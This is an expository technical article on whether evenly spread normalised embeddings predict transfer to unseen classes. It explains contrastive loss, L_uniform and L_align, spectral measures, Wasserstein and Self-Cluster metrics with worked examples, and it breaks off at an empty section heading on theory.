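# Embedding uniformity on the hypersphere as a predictor of transfer to unseen classes

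## Embeddings, the unit sphere and what counts as transfer to unseen classes

Many neural networks turn each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers called an embedding. A well-trained network gives similar embeddings to similar inputs. When scaled to length one, each embedding is a point on the surface of a sphere, usually in a hundred or more dimensions. Since 2020, several researchers have argued that the more evenly these points cover the sphere, the better the network will handle classes that were absent from its training data, provided that related inputs stay close together. Wang and Isola (2020) made the idea widely known in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*. Sinha, Roth and colleagues (2020) stated it for new tasks in general in *Uniform Priors for Data-Efficient Transfer*, writing that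 the most transferable features "have high uniformity in the embedding space".

A standard test case is CUB200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 classes of bird. *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning* (Roth, Milbich and colleagues, 2020) follows the usual split, in which the network trains on the first 100 classes (5,864 photographs) and then has to group 5,924 photographs of the other 100. Its training includes no names or examples of the new birds, so it is judged only on whether it places photographs of the same species near each other. If evenly spread embeddings do predict transfer, someone could guess, without labelling any new birds, which of ten trained networks will do best on them by measuring how evenly each network spreads its embeddings.

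### From vectors to points on a sphere

An embedding is a vector of m numbers that one of the network's last layers produces for each photograph. In the experiments of Roth and colleagues, m is 128 for ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and typically 512 for the older GoogLeNet. Normalisation divides the vector by its length, which keeps its direction and sets its length to 1. The possible results form the unit hypersphere, which is a circle when m is 2, the surface of a ball when m is 3, and the higher-dimensional equivalent when m is larger.

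One reason to discard the length, as Wang and Isola explain, is that the usual training scores depend on products of vectors, so a network could make its scores more decisive by lengthening all its vectors without arranging them any better. There is also some evidence that normalising improves accuracy, from Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020) in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*. But it doesn't always help. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, got substantially better results with ordinary squared distance than with a comparison of directions alone. Wang and Isola remarked in 2020 that nobody had rigorously explained why the sphere is a good place to put embeddings.

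The standard way to compare two directions is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. For vectors of length one it equals the dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up. It also fixes the distance. The squared distance between any vectors a and b is |a|² + |b|² − 2a·b, and when both lengths are 1 this becomes

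squared distance = 2 − 2 × cosine.

A cosine of 0.9 therefore means a distance of about 0.45, points at a right angle are about 1.41 apart, and opposite points are 2 apart. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) uses this identity in the training loss of its image network. In a retrieval test, the nearest neighbour by distance is always the neighbour with the highest cosine, so researchers can use either measure.

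If points are distributed uniformly at random on the unit sphere in m dimensions, the cosine between two of them has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√m, which is about 0.09 for 128 dimensions. Nearly all pairs are therefore close to a right angle. In an evenly spread set of embeddings, most pairs of inputs are almost unrelated, and a cosine of 0.5 is unusually high.

### The contrastive loss

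Much of the evidence comes from networks that researchers trained with a contrastive loss, a score that training tries to make small. Take one input, the anchor. Pair it with a positive, an input that should land close to it, and with M negatives, usually other inputs drawn at random. Let p be the cosine between anchor and positive, and n₁ to n_M the cosines between the anchor and the negatives. The loss for this anchor is

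loss = −log [ e^(p/τ) / ( e^(p/τ) + e^(n₁/τ) + … + e^(n_M/τ) ) ].

The fraction lies between 0 and 1 and can be read as the probability of picking the true partner from M + 1 candidates. Training can raise it by moving the positive closer or by moving the negatives away. Since each input serves as a negative for many others, moving negatives away pushes all embeddings apart, which explains the link with even spread. Wang and Isola named the two effects alignment (positive pairs lie close together) and uniformity (the points as a whole spread evenly), and gave each its own formula.

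The temperature τ is a positive number that sets how strongly a difference in cosine affects the loss. Suppose the positive has cosine 0.8 and the only negative has cosine 0.6. With τ = 1 the fraction is 0.55, which leaves much of the loss still to be removed. With τ = 0.1 it is 0.88. At low temperatures the loss therefore depends mostly on the few negatives closest to the anchor, while at high temperatures distant ones matter nearly as much. The number of negatives also varies widely, and Wang and Isola cite a system that used 65,536.

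There are two common ways to choose the positive. In self-supervised learning, which uses no class labels, the positive is an altered copy of the anchor. The two might be random crops of the same photograph, perhaps with shifted colours, and are called an augmentation pair. When labels are available, the positive can be a different photograph of the same class, which makes a same-class pair. Khosla and colleagues built a loss that treats every other member of the anchor's class in the batch as a positive.

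Two photographs of different sparrows of the same species are a positive pair under the labelled loss, which pulls their embeddings together, but a negative pair under the self-supervised loss, which pushes them apart like any other two pictures. So a network can place augmentation pairs very close together and still scatter a species across the sphere. A low average distance between positive pairs therefore means little unless one knows which pairs were included.

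The layer the numbers come from also matters. Khosla and colleagues take an embedding of 2,048 numbers, pass it through a small extra network that outputs 128, compute the loss on those 128, and discard the extra network after training. The loss is therefore computed on a different sphere from the one the user works on. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) point out in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* that public repositories typically provide only the part of the model that remains, so anyone comparing published models has to measure the embeddings from that part.

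### Five tests that go by the name of transfer

"Transfer" covers several tests that differ in whether the classes are new to the network and in how many target labels (labels for the new data) they require.

| Test | Are the classes new? | Does it use target labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot retrieval | Yes | Only for scoring |
| Few-shot classification | Yes | A few per class, often one or five |
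| Classification from class names | Only if pretraining did not include them | No, only the names |
| Domain adaptation with shared labels | No | Only for scoring |
| Linear probing | Sometimes | Yes, normally a full training set |

The bird test measures zero-shot retrieval. *Deep Metric Learning with BIER* (2018) describes the procedure, which embeds every test photograph and uses each in turn as a query to find the K most similar photographs among the rest. A query succeeds if at least one of those K photographs has the same label. Recall@K is the share of queries that succeed, so Recall@1 considers only the nearest neighbour. Guessing would give a Recall@1 of about 1% on the hundred held-out bird classes.

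Real networks start far above that. Roth and colleagues measured networks that had trained only on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and whose final layer still had random values. These networks scored between 44% and 49% on the held-out birds before any training on CUB200-2011. ImageNet contains many birds, so even in this comparatively clean test, "unseen" strictly means only that the classes were absent from the last stage of training.

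Unseen classes also vary in how much they resemble the training classes. A network trained on sparrows should transfer better to other sparrows than to penguins, so a result from one split might not carry over to another, whatever the embeddings look like. The benchmark in *Characterizing Generalization under Out-Of-Distribution Shifts in Deep Metric Learning* (2021) therefore replaces the single split with a series of increasingly difficult ones, including nine for the bird dataset. *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* (2026) supports this concern with a mathematical analysis of a small two-layer classifier. In that model, an unseen class forms a tighter cluster the more it resembles the training classes. Telling two unseen classes apart is harder, because it also requires that they don't both map onto the same training class.

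Few-shot classification provides a few labelled examples of each new class. Snell and colleagues average the embeddings of each class's examples and assign every other input to the class with the nearest average. In their main photographic test, they train the network on 64 classes, use another 16 for monitoring and test on 20 others. Their 2017 network chose among five new classes at a time and was right 49% of the time with one labelled example per class and 68% with five. Even a few labels make a large difference, so few-shot scores and retrieval scores are not interchangeable.

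Classification from class names needs a model that embeds text and images in the same space. The best-known early example is CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). A user writes a phrase such as "a photo of a sparrow" for each class, and the model assigns the image to the phrase whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. People call this zero-shot classification, but they use "zero-shot" in two senses. In the strict sense, which *Interpretable Zero-shot Learning with Infinite Class Concepts* (2025) sets out, the training and test classes do not overlap. A generalised version of the test includes both training classes and unseen ones. The CLIP paper explicitly uses the term more broadly, for datasets the model did not train on, and a model trained on captions from across the web has probably had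 examples of most ordinary objects in its training data. In the experiments of *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), average accuracy was markedly lower on concepts that never occurred in the pretraining data. A good score from class names is therefore weak evidence about unseen classes unless someone has checked what was in the training set.

Domain adaptation with shared labels changes the source of the data but keeps the classes. Sinha and colleagues train a network on one collection of digits and test it on another, without any labels from the second. This is a fair test of robustness, but both collections contain the same digits. They used this test when they varied the evenness of the embeddings by degrees, so that experiment does not measure transfer to unseen classes.

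Linear probing is the most common test in work on self-supervised learning. The researcher freezes the network, embeds a labelled training set from the target task, and fits a linear classifier to the embeddings. Grill and colleagues, for instance, train on ImageNet photographs without labels and then use the ImageNet labels to fit the classifier, so the network has already seen thousands of pictures of the target classes. Even when the target classes are new, the probe learns from their labels which directions matter and can ignore the rest. Retrieval has no such fitting step, so every direction in the embedding affects the distance, whether or not it is useful. Wang and Isola evaluated their encoders with classifiers and other models fitted to target labels, so their results are only indirect evidence about transfer to unseen classes.

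Some tests that look like retrieval also belong here. Arputharaj and colleagues add a nearest-neighbour test to their probe, which gives each test image the label of the closest image in the full labelled training split. This test involves no fitting but uses all the target labels.

Whether even spread on the sphere appears to help seems to depend on the test. *Predict and Reconstruct* (2026), a study of language models, found that one training method covered the sphere more evenly than another but reached similar accuracy under a linear probe. The paper suggests that linear classifiers benefit mainly from tight clusters, and it predicts, without testing this, that the advantage of even spread would show up in retrieval instead. Arputharaj and colleagues come closer to testing that prediction. Across their 260 vision models, a measure of departure from even spread tracked nearest-neighbour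 accuracy more closely than probe accuracy on all six main datasets.

Only retrieval, few-shot classification and classification from class names can test a network on unseen classes without a full labelled training set, so they are the direct tests of whether embedding uniformity predicts transfer to those classes.

### Correlation and prediction

Researchers usually report the link between spread and performance as a correlation across a set of models, a number between −1 and 1. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the points of a plot follow a straight line. Spearman's replaces each value by its rank and measures how well the two rankings agree, so a curved relation can still score 1 if it always rises. Kendall's is the share of model pairs on which the two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. Arputharaj and colleagues prefer Spearman's to Pearson's because they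 have no reason to expect a straight line. On the usual measure of uniformity, L_uniform, lower values mean more even spread, so a negative correlation with accuracy supports the claim.

If a measure predicts transfer, a researcher should be able to use it to rank models that were not used to find the correlation. In the bird example, the researcher would measure the spread of new networks' embeddings, write down the expected order, and only then compute Recall@1.

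A correlation across models can overstate the evidence because models come in families, and twenty variants of one design are not twenty independent observations. Arputharaj and colleagues allow for this by grouping models with the same base architecture, embedding size and training objective, and resampling whole groups when they estimate uncertainty. A measure may also only distinguish between families, which would make it useless for choosing a model within one. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) checks for this with a different kind of score, which estimates how well a vision model and a text model will work together. The score's main component still correlated with retrieval performance within each of six vision families. The median Spearman correlation was 0.80, though it fell to 0.43 among models trained for classification. This makes it unlikely that the score only distinguishes between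 families, but the check reuses the models that produced the original correlation.

A correlation can also be too weak to help someone choose between networks. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) tested quantities computed from a network's weights alone, not measures of embedding spread. After resetting layers of an image network to random values, the researchers found weak correlations between several of these quantities and accuracy. But networks with strong accuracy and networks at chance level often had the same values, and a straight-line fit explained almost none of the variation.

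## How spread and alignment are measured

Ranking ten bird networks by how evenly they spread their embeddings requires a measure of evenness, and testing the claim also requires a measure of how close together the embeddings of related inputs are. Wang and Isola proposed the usual measures, L_uniform for evenness and L_align for closeness. Other researchers have since added measures based on covariances and singular values. These can give conflicting results for the same network because each is insensitive to a different kind of unevenness.

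### L_align and L_uniform

L_align is the average distance between the two members of a positive pair, raised to a power α. With α = 2, the default in Wang and Isola's code, the formula is

L_align = average of |a − b|² over positive pairs (a, b).

Alignment is the mean squared distance between the embeddings of paired inputs, which on the unit sphere equals 2 minus twice their mean cosine similarity. It is 0 when the two embeddings in every pair are identical and about 2 when paired inputs are no closer than unrelated ones.

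L_uniform ignores which inputs belong together. It takes pairs (u, v) of embeddings at random and computes

L_uniform = log [ average of e^(−t|u − v|²) ],

where log is the natural logarithm and t is a positive constant, usually 2. With t = 2, two identical embeddings add 1 to the sum behind the average. Two embeddings with a cosine of 0.5 add 0.14, two at right angles add 0.018, and two opposite ones add 0.0003. The result therefore depends heavily on how many pairs lie close together and hardly at all on whether distant pairs are far apart or very far apart. Since the lowest possible value is close to −2t in high dimensions, scores computed with different values of t are not comparable.

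Wang and Isola's code for the two measures takes only a few lines. It works as follows:

1. Embed N positive pairs and divide each embedding by its length. Call the first members x₁ to x_N and the second members y₁ to y_N.
2. For L_align, compute the squared distance from each x to its own y and average the N results.
3. For L_uniform, compute the squared distance between every two different x's, which gives N(N − 1)/2 numbers. Multiply each by −2, take the exponential, average, and take the logarithm.
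4. Repeat step 3 for the y's and average the two values.

Step 3 leaves out the distance from each embedding to itself, which affects the score most in small batches. For a batch of 128 drawn from an even spread in 128 dimensions, L_uniform is about −3.94 without these self-pairs. Including them adds 128 distances of zero and moves it to about −3.61. With a batch of 768, the largest that Wang and Isola list for their main comparisons, the shift shrinks to 0.06. Wang and Isola point out that leaving self-pairs out can push the estimate below the theoretical minimum. For example, a batch of two opposite embeddings scores −8. Both versions converge to the same value as the batch grows, so it is best to use large batches and one convention throughout.

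### Why the mean distance will not do

A simpler measure of spread would be the average distance between embeddings. Wang and Isola reject it because any distribution with a mean of zero optimises it. Strictly, the argument holds for dot products and squared distances. If μ is the mean of all the embeddings, then

average of |u − v|² = 2 − 2|μ|².

Nothing about the arrangement matters except its mean. Put half of the bird photographs at one point of the sphere and the other half at the opposite point. The two halves cancel, μ is zero, and the average squared distance is 2, the highest possible value and exactly what a perfectly even spread gives. Yet the network has reduced 200 species to two points. (The plain, unsquared mean distance does separate these cases, but only weakly: it is 1 for the two points and about 1.41 for an even spread in many dimensions.)

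The exponential in L_uniform removes the problem. In the two-point arrangement, half of the random pairs coincide, so the average of the exponentials is about 0.5 and L_uniform is −0.69, far from the best possible score. Wang and Isola prove that only the perfectly even distribution minimises L_uniform. They also prove that N points placed to minimise the average of the exponentials approach an even spread as N grows. The worst score, 0, occurs only when every input lands on the same point.

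### What the values mean

The minimum depends on the number of dimensions m. Wang and Isola give it exactly. Writing h for m/2, it is

minimum = −2t + log( 1 + t²/h + t⁴/(2h(h + 1)) + t⁶/(6h(h + 1)(h + 2)) + … ).

For t = 2 and m = 128, the sum is 1 + 0.0625 + 0.0019 + …, or about 1.064, and the minimum is −4 + 0.06 = −3.94. On a circle, where h is 1, the sum is 11.3 and the minimum is −1.58. As m increases, the minimum falls towards −4, which is the score when every pair is exactly at right angles.

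| Arrangement | Average of e^(−2\|u − v\|²) | L_uniform |
|---|---|---|
| All embeddings at one point | 1 | 0 |
| Half at one point, half at the opposite point | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| Even spread on a circle | 0.21 | −1.58 |
| 100 classes, each a single point, all at right angles | 0.028 | −3.57 |
| Even spread in 128 dimensions | 0.019 | −3.94 |

The fourth row matters most for transfer. It describes a hypothetical network that maps every photograph of a species to one point and places the 100 training species at right angles to each other. A random pair of photographs has a one in a hundred chance of sharing a species, in which case it contributes 1 to the average. Any other pair contributes e^(−4), or 0.018. The average is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.018 = 0.028, and its logarithm is −3.57, about nine tenths of the way from total collapse to a perfect score. The network achieves this score despite discarding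 every difference between photographs of the same species, including differences in pose, plumage or build that might separate unseen species.

Real networks often score worse on L_uniform than a network with 100 fully collapsed classes would. In *Rethinking the Uniformity Metric in Self-Supervised Learning*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained several self-supervised networks with 256-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Two of them scored worse than the collapsed network would: BYOL, the method of Grill and colleagues, at −2.87, and SimSiam, a simplified relative, at −3.29. A good L_uniform value is therefore not evidence that a network has kept any variation within its classes.

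### How much tight classes cost

Packing each class tightly and spreading the whole set evenly do conflict to some degree, and a short derivation shows by how much. Suppose the data fall into K classes of equal size, and let A be the same-class L_align, the average squared distance between two random members of a class. Two random inputs share a class with probability 1/K. All the terms in the average are positive, so dropping the pairs from different classes can only reduce it:

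average of e^(−t|u − v|²) ≥ (1/K) × [ average of e^(−t|u − v|²) over same-class pairs ].

Jensen's inequality states that for a convex function, such as the exponential, the average of the function is at least the function of the average. The bracket is therefore at least e^(−tA). Taking logarithms gives

L_uniform ≥ −log K − t × A.

When there are few classes, a network can't produce both tight classes and an even spread. With ten classes and t = 2, L_uniform can't go below −2.30 if every class collapses completely (A = 0). To reach −3.94, A would have to be at least 0.82, which corresponds to a mean same-class cosine of at most 0.59. With two classes, the cosine could be at most about 0.19.

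With 100 classes and A = 0, the formula gives a lower bound of −4.61 on L_uniform. This is below the minimum for any spread, so the bound rules nothing out. Including the pairs from different classes gives a tighter bound. The average squared distance over all pairs is at most 2, as the formula for the mean distance shows, so the average between classes is at most (2K − A)/(K − 1). Applying Jensen's inequality to these pairs as well gives a lower bound of −3.60 for 100 fully collapsed classes, just below the −3.57 in the table. A same-class cosine of 0.75 (A = 0.5) lowers the bound to −3.85, most of the way to the overall minimum. L_uniform therefore hardly distinguishes moderately tight classes from very loose ones.

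For augmentation pairs, the conflict nearly disappears because each photograph and its altered copies form their own "class", so K is the number of photographs. With the 5,864 training photographs of CUB200-2011, −log K is −8.7, which imposes no constraint. Wang and Isola note that perfect alignment and perfect uniformity are still incompatible on any finite dataset, because a finite number of points can't cover a sphere, but a network can come very close to both. How to interpret a reported trade-off between alignment and uniformity therefore depends heavily on which pairs the paper used.

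### Which data to measure

All these quantities are averages over a set of inputs, and the set can come from the training classes or from the new ones.

Roth and colleagues took their measurements on the training data. Anyone can do this before the new classes are available, so it comes closest to predicting transfer in advance. However, it assumes that the embeddings of unseen classes will resemble those of seen ones. This is risky because a network can score excellently on the training birds, as the one with 100 collapsed classes does, and that score would not show whether a new species forms its own cluster or overlaps an existing one.

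The second option is to measure the new data without labels. Arputharaj and colleagues did this for each of their target datasets. Neither L_uniform nor L_align on augmentation pairs needs labels, so someone with a folder of unlabeled bird photographs could compute both. This shows how the network spreads the new inputs, but it requires having them already. In *IDEST*, Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026) tried both options with a different quantity, the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of degrees of freedom needed to describe the surface on which embeddings lie. They measured it on each target dataset and, separately, on ImageNet alone, then compared both sets of values with accuracy on the targets.

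In a third arrangement, Wang and Isola computed L_align, L_uniform and task performance on the same validation data. Their positive pairs were two augmentations of one image or, for text, two neighbouring sentences, so neither measure used class labels. Their results show whether the measures and performance are related on one collection of data, but not whether a measurement on one set of classes carries over to another.

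Same-class alignment on the new data requires the labels of the new classes, and somebody who has those labels can compute Recall@1 directly instead of predicting it. If all photographs of each new species map to a single point that no other species shares, same-class L_align is 0 and Recall@1 is 100% by definition, so a strong correlation between the two is partly built into how they are defined. They can still differ. A species split into two tight clumps on opposite sides of the sphere has a same-class L_align of 2, no better than chance, yet every photograph can have a nearest neighbour of its own species. Even so, a predictor that combines L_uniform with same-class L_align on labelled target data already includes part of what it is meant to predict.

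Class labels don't cause this problem on the training data, where they are already available. Roth and colleagues used them to compute the mean distance between members of a class and the mean distance between class centres. They divided the first by the second and called the ratio embedding space density. The name is slightly confusing because a *higher* density means looser classes. "Dense" here means that the classes fill more of the gaps between them.

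### Dimensional collapse and the case against L_uniform

Embeddings can avoid collapsing to a point and still use only part of the sphere. In dimensional collapse, they vary along only a few of the available directions, like points on the equator of a globe. For example, a network with 128 outputs may effectively use only 30 dimensions.

In principle, L_uniform reflects this. Points spread evenly around the equator of a ball score −1.58, while points spread evenly over its whole surface score −2.08. In high dimensions, though, the difference almost disappears. Embeddings spread evenly over k dimensions score roughly −4 + 8/k when k is large. The score is −3.94 with all 128 dimensions in use and −3.88 with only 64. If the network loses about 80% of its dimensions, leaving 26, it still scores −3.70, which is better than the score for the hundred collapsed classes.

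Fang and colleagues examined this weakness formally. They set out four properties that a measure of uniformity should have:

- **Order.** Shuffling the inputs should leave the measure unchanged.
- **Copies of inputs.** Duplicating the whole dataset should leave it unchanged.
- **Copies of features.** Repeating every embedding's list of numbers, so that m coordinates become 2m, should make the measured uniformity worse, because the extra coordinates are redundant.
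- **Empty features.** Appending zeros to every embedding should also make it worse, because the points now occupy a smaller part of a larger space.

They prove that L_uniform has the first property and lacks the other three, though some of these failures are more serious than others. The failure under duplication is a minor estimation problem. Duplicating the data worsens L_uniform because the usual code counts the zero-distance pair formed by each embedding and its copy but leaves out self-pairs. When self-pairs are included, L_uniform doesn't change, and when they are left out, it changes by only about 0.03 with 1,000 embeddings.

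Repeating the features improves L_uniform in their proof and in their test because the doubled vectors have length √2 and so lie further apart. Scaling them back to length one, as the definition on the sphere requires, restores the original distances and the original score. Repetition then no longer improves the score, but this still violates the property, which requires the score to get worse.

Appending zeros to every embedding changes no distances, so L_uniform stays the same. Whether this is a fault depends on what one wants to compare. A ring that scores −1.58 is spread as evenly as possible on a circle, but the same ring is not evenly spread on a sphere in three dimensions. Subtracting the minimum L_uniform for the relevant dimension would give a gap of 0 on the circle and 0.50 on the sphere. Wang and Isola suggest a similar offset to keep the training loss from going negative. With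 this correction, the score changes when zeros are appended, but it barely helps detect lost dimensions in practice, because embeddings that lose half of 128 dimensions still have a gap of only 0.06.

Tests on constructed data confirm that the signal is small. Fang and colleagues drew vectors from a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction, scaled them to length one, and set a chosen share of the coordinates to zero. L_uniform stayed almost constant up to a share of 80%. When they varied the number of dimensions, its values for shares of 25%, 50% and 75% became indistinguishable from about 256 dimensions upwards, which is the ordinary range for embeddings.

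### A distance to an even Gaussian

Fang and colleagues propose replacing L_uniform with a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the mass of one distribution to turn it into another. The natural target is the even distribution on the sphere, but distances to it are hard to compute. They therefore use a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/m in each of the m directions, whose coordinates closely match those of an even spread once m reaches about 16. They also treat the embeddings as Gaussian, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The distance then has a closed form:

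W₂ = √( |μ|² + 1 + tr(Σ) − (2/√m) × tr(Σ^½) ).

Here tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and Σ^½ is the matrix square root, so tr(Σ^½) is the sum of the standard deviations along the principal directions. Lower values mean a more even spread. For embeddings of length one, |μ|² and tr(Σ) always add up to 1, which leaves

W₂ = √( 2 − (2/√m) × tr(Σ^½) ).

W₂ depends only on the sum of the standard deviations. It ranges from 0 for an even spread to √2, or about 1.41, for total collapse. If the embeddings spread evenly over k of m dimensions, W₂ is √(2 − 2√(k/m)). Losing half the dimensions therefore raises it from 0 to 0.77, and losing 80% raises it to 1.05, whatever m is. This agrees with the constructed-data tests, where W₂ depended on the share of zeroed coordinates and not on the total number. Fang and colleagues prove that W₂ has all four properties, though they acknowledge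 that these may not fully describe an ideal measure.

The contrast also appears in trained networks. On CIFAR-100, a network that Fang and colleagues trained directly on L_align and L_uniform had an L_uniform of −3.82 and a W₂ of 0.95. A contrastive network with W₂ added to its loss had an L_uniform of −3.86 and a W₂ of 0.28. The two networks have nearly the same L_uniform, but the first network's W₂ is closer to the value for total collapse than to the value for an even spread.

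But W₂ is insensitive to clumping, because it uses only the mean and the covariance. Suppose the inputs are divided equally among the 256 points where the coordinate axes meet the sphere in 128 dimensions. The mean is zero and the variance is 1/128 in every direction, so W₂ is exactly 0, a perfect score, even though the embeddings occupy only 256 points. L_uniform is −3.81, slightly above its minimum of −3.94, so it does reflect the clumping. Neither metric can replace the other, because L_uniform is better at detecting clumps but worse at detecting lost dimensions.

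### Measures based on singular values

Another way to look for dimensional collapse is to measure how far the embeddings extend in each direction. N embeddings of d numbers each form the rows of an N × d matrix. A singular value decomposition of this matrix finds perpendicular directions, ordered by how far the embeddings extend along them, and gives each a singular value that measures this extent. Equal singular values mean that the embeddings use every direction equally, while a set of mostly near-zero values indicates dimensional collapse. Papers often summarize the singular values in one of three ways.

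Roth and colleagues introduced **spectral decay**, the measure that they linked to Recall@1. They divide the singular values by their sum, which gives shares s₁ to s_D, and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal shares to these:

ρ = −log D − (1/D) × ( log s₁ + … + log s_D ).

ρ is 0 when all directions have equal shares, and a higher ρ means the embeddings make substantial use of fewer directions. It is computed on the training embeddings of all classes pooled together. Roth and colleagues leave out the largest singular value because it can obscure the rest. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Simultaneous Similarity-based Self-Distillation for Deep Metric Learning* (Roth, Milbich and colleagues, 2021), leaves out the first ten of 128, on the grounds that networks with the same loss have very similar leading values. Both choices are reasonable, but they put the two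 papers' ρ values on different scales.

**RankMe**, as Arputharaj and colleagues define it, uses the same shares and takes the exponential of their entropy:

RankMe = exp( −s₁ log s₁ − … − s_d log s_d ).

It is an effective count of directions. It equals d when there are d equal singular values, and 1 when only one is non-zero.

**NE-Sum** is the sum of the covariance matrix's eigenvalues divided by the largest eigenvalue. The eigenvalues are the variances along the principal directions. NE-Sum again ranges from 1 to d, but it depends only on the largest eigenvalue's share of the total variance.

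A made-up example with four directions shows how differently the three can respond. It assumes centred data and keeps all the singular values.

| Shares of the four singular values | Spectral decay (lower is more even) | RankMe (higher is more even) | NE-Sum (higher is more even) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.43 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.01 | 0.60 | 3.1 | 3.0 |

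RankMe and NE-Sum rate the third row as more even than the second, but spectral decay reverses the order because it averages logarithms. A single nearly unused direction therefore affects spectral decay heavily, and a completely unused one makes ρ infinite. RankMe weights each logarithm by its direction's share, so tiny directions barely affect it. A result obtained with spectral decay may therefore not hold for RankMe, even though both papers would describe it as a finding about "the number of directions".

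Arputharaj and colleagues tested RankMe and NE-Sum more systematically on artificial spectra. They set the i-th eigenvalue proportional to i^(−a) and sorted the eigenvalues from largest to smallest. They varied a from −2 to 2 and the dimension d from 100 to 5,000. At a = 0, all the eigenvalues are equal. Positive values of a give a few dominant directions and a long tail, while negative values give a mostly flat spectrum with a sharp drop at the end. The spectra with negative a resembled those of real networks with about 1,000 dimensions.

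Both measures peaked at a = 0 for every dimension, as they should. Near that peak, NE-Sum changed steeply while RankMe changed little, so that at a = −1 NE-Sum had fallen to half of its maximum and RankMe to about 93%. Two networks with nearly flat spectra could therefore have similar RankMe values but quite different NE-Sum values. The test shows how the measures respond to a known spectrum, but it can't be used to judge which response is more useful because it involves no images or accuracy measurements.

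None of these summaries distinguishes useful variation from noise. A network that added random numbers to its unused directions would score better on all three. This is why Arputharaj and colleagues suspect that RankMe detects collapse reliably but measures representation quality less well.

### Self-Cluster

Self-Cluster compares the cosines between embeddings with those expected from an even spread. After scaling N embeddings to length one, let S be the sum of the squared cosines over all ordered pairs, self-pairs included. This is the squared Frobenius norm of the N × N matrix of cosines. (Arputharaj and colleagues print the norm without the square, but the mean and maximum they give are those of the squared norm.) An even spread in d dimensions has an expected S of N + N(N − 1)/d, and total collapse gives N². Self-Cluster rescales S so that the first case scores 0 and the second scores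 1:

Self-Cluster = ( S − N − N(N − 1)/d ) / ( N² − N − N(N − 1)/d ).

If q is the average squared cosine between two different inputs, the formula simplifies to (q − 1/d)/(1 − 1/d). The measure is therefore positive when squared cosines average more than 1/d.

Clumped embeddings can pass this test. For example, inputs in d dimensions could be split equally among d points at right angles to each other. Two random inputs have a squared cosine of 1 if they share a point, which happens with probability 1/d, and 0 otherwise. The average over all pairs is therefore 1/d, the same as for an even spread. With self-pairs accounted for exactly, Self-Cluster is −1/(N − 1), slightly below the ideal score of 0. The 100 collapsed bird classes in 128 dimensions score about 0.002. But two opposite points score 1, the same as a single point, because squaring removes the sign of the cosine.

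Arputharaj and colleagues classify Self-Cluster as a measure of relations between pairs. They also note that one can compute it from a d × d matrix, summed batch by batch, instead of the N × N matrix of cosines, which saves a lot of memory on large datasets. By the same identity, S equals the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values. Self-Cluster is therefore another summary of the spectrum and can't detect clumps that leave it flat.

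### Sample size, dimension and layer

Measures based on singular values need many samples. With fewer inputs than dimensions, some singular values are zero for any network, and RankMe can't exceed the number of inputs. Mordacq and colleagues observe that work on self-supervised vision models often uses about as many samples as dimensions. Even with more samples, chance makes the singular values unequal. If a network spread the 5,864 training photographs of birds perfectly evenly in 128 dimensions (about 46 photographs per dimension), random-matrix theory would predict an NE-Sum of roughly 97 instead of the ideal 128. With as many samples as dimensions, NE-Sum would be only about a quarter of the ideal. Sample size affects L_uniform without self-pairs and Self-Cluster less, because their formulas remove the self-pairs and average over the rest. Comparing networks on different numbers of inputs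 is therefore riskier with measures based on singular values.

In any number of dimensions, total collapse scores 1.41 on W₂ and 1 on Self-Cluster, and a perfectly even spread scores 0 on both. The best possible scores on L_uniform, RankMe and NE-Sum, however, depend on the number of dimensions, d. The effect on L_uniform is small at common sizes, where its minimum moves only from −3.94 to −3.98 between 128 and 512 dimensions. RankMe and NE-Sum have a maximum of d, so larger embeddings tend to score higher. Arputharaj and colleagues tried dividing by d. In their artificial spectra, this removed the effect when the spectrum was flat or dropped off only at the end, but not when a few directions dominated. With eigenvalues proportional to 1/i, NE-Sum is 5.2 in 100 dimensions and 9.1 in 5,000, so dividing by d makes the larger embedding's score nearly 30 times lower, although the spectrum has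 the same shape. In general, neither the original scores nor the divided ones allow a fair comparison across sizes.

The choice of layer probably matters most. Many self-supervised networks are trained with a loss computed on the output of a small extra network, the projector, but users keep only the backbone beneath it. RankMe's inventors computed it on the projector's output. Arputharaj and colleagues used the backbone's output or, for supervised models, the layer before the classifier. Mordacq and colleagues likewise used whatever representation each model passes to its classifier. They add that RankMe suits mainly joint-embedding networks, which learn to give similar embeddings to different views of an image, because it targets the kind of collapse those networks are prone to. Wang and Isola computed L_align and L_uniform on the final output but in some experiments tested performance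 on an earlier layer, so those experiments measured the losses and the performance on different vectors.

Scores from different layers can differ for reasons unrelated to quality. The backbone of a standard ResNet outputs no negative numbers, because its last step replaces them with zero. All its embeddings lie in the part of the sphere where every coordinate is zero or positive, so no cosine between them is negative. If they filled that region evenly, the average cosine would be about 0.64 and L_uniform about −1.45. A projector whose outputs can take either sign could reach an L_uniform of −3.94. Comparing the two scores would suggest that the backbone's embeddings had collapsed severely, even though they were spread as evenly as their region allows. This problem mostly disappears in deep metric learning, because the loss and the retrieval test usually use the same embedding.

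## Theory: why spread should help, and where the argument fails

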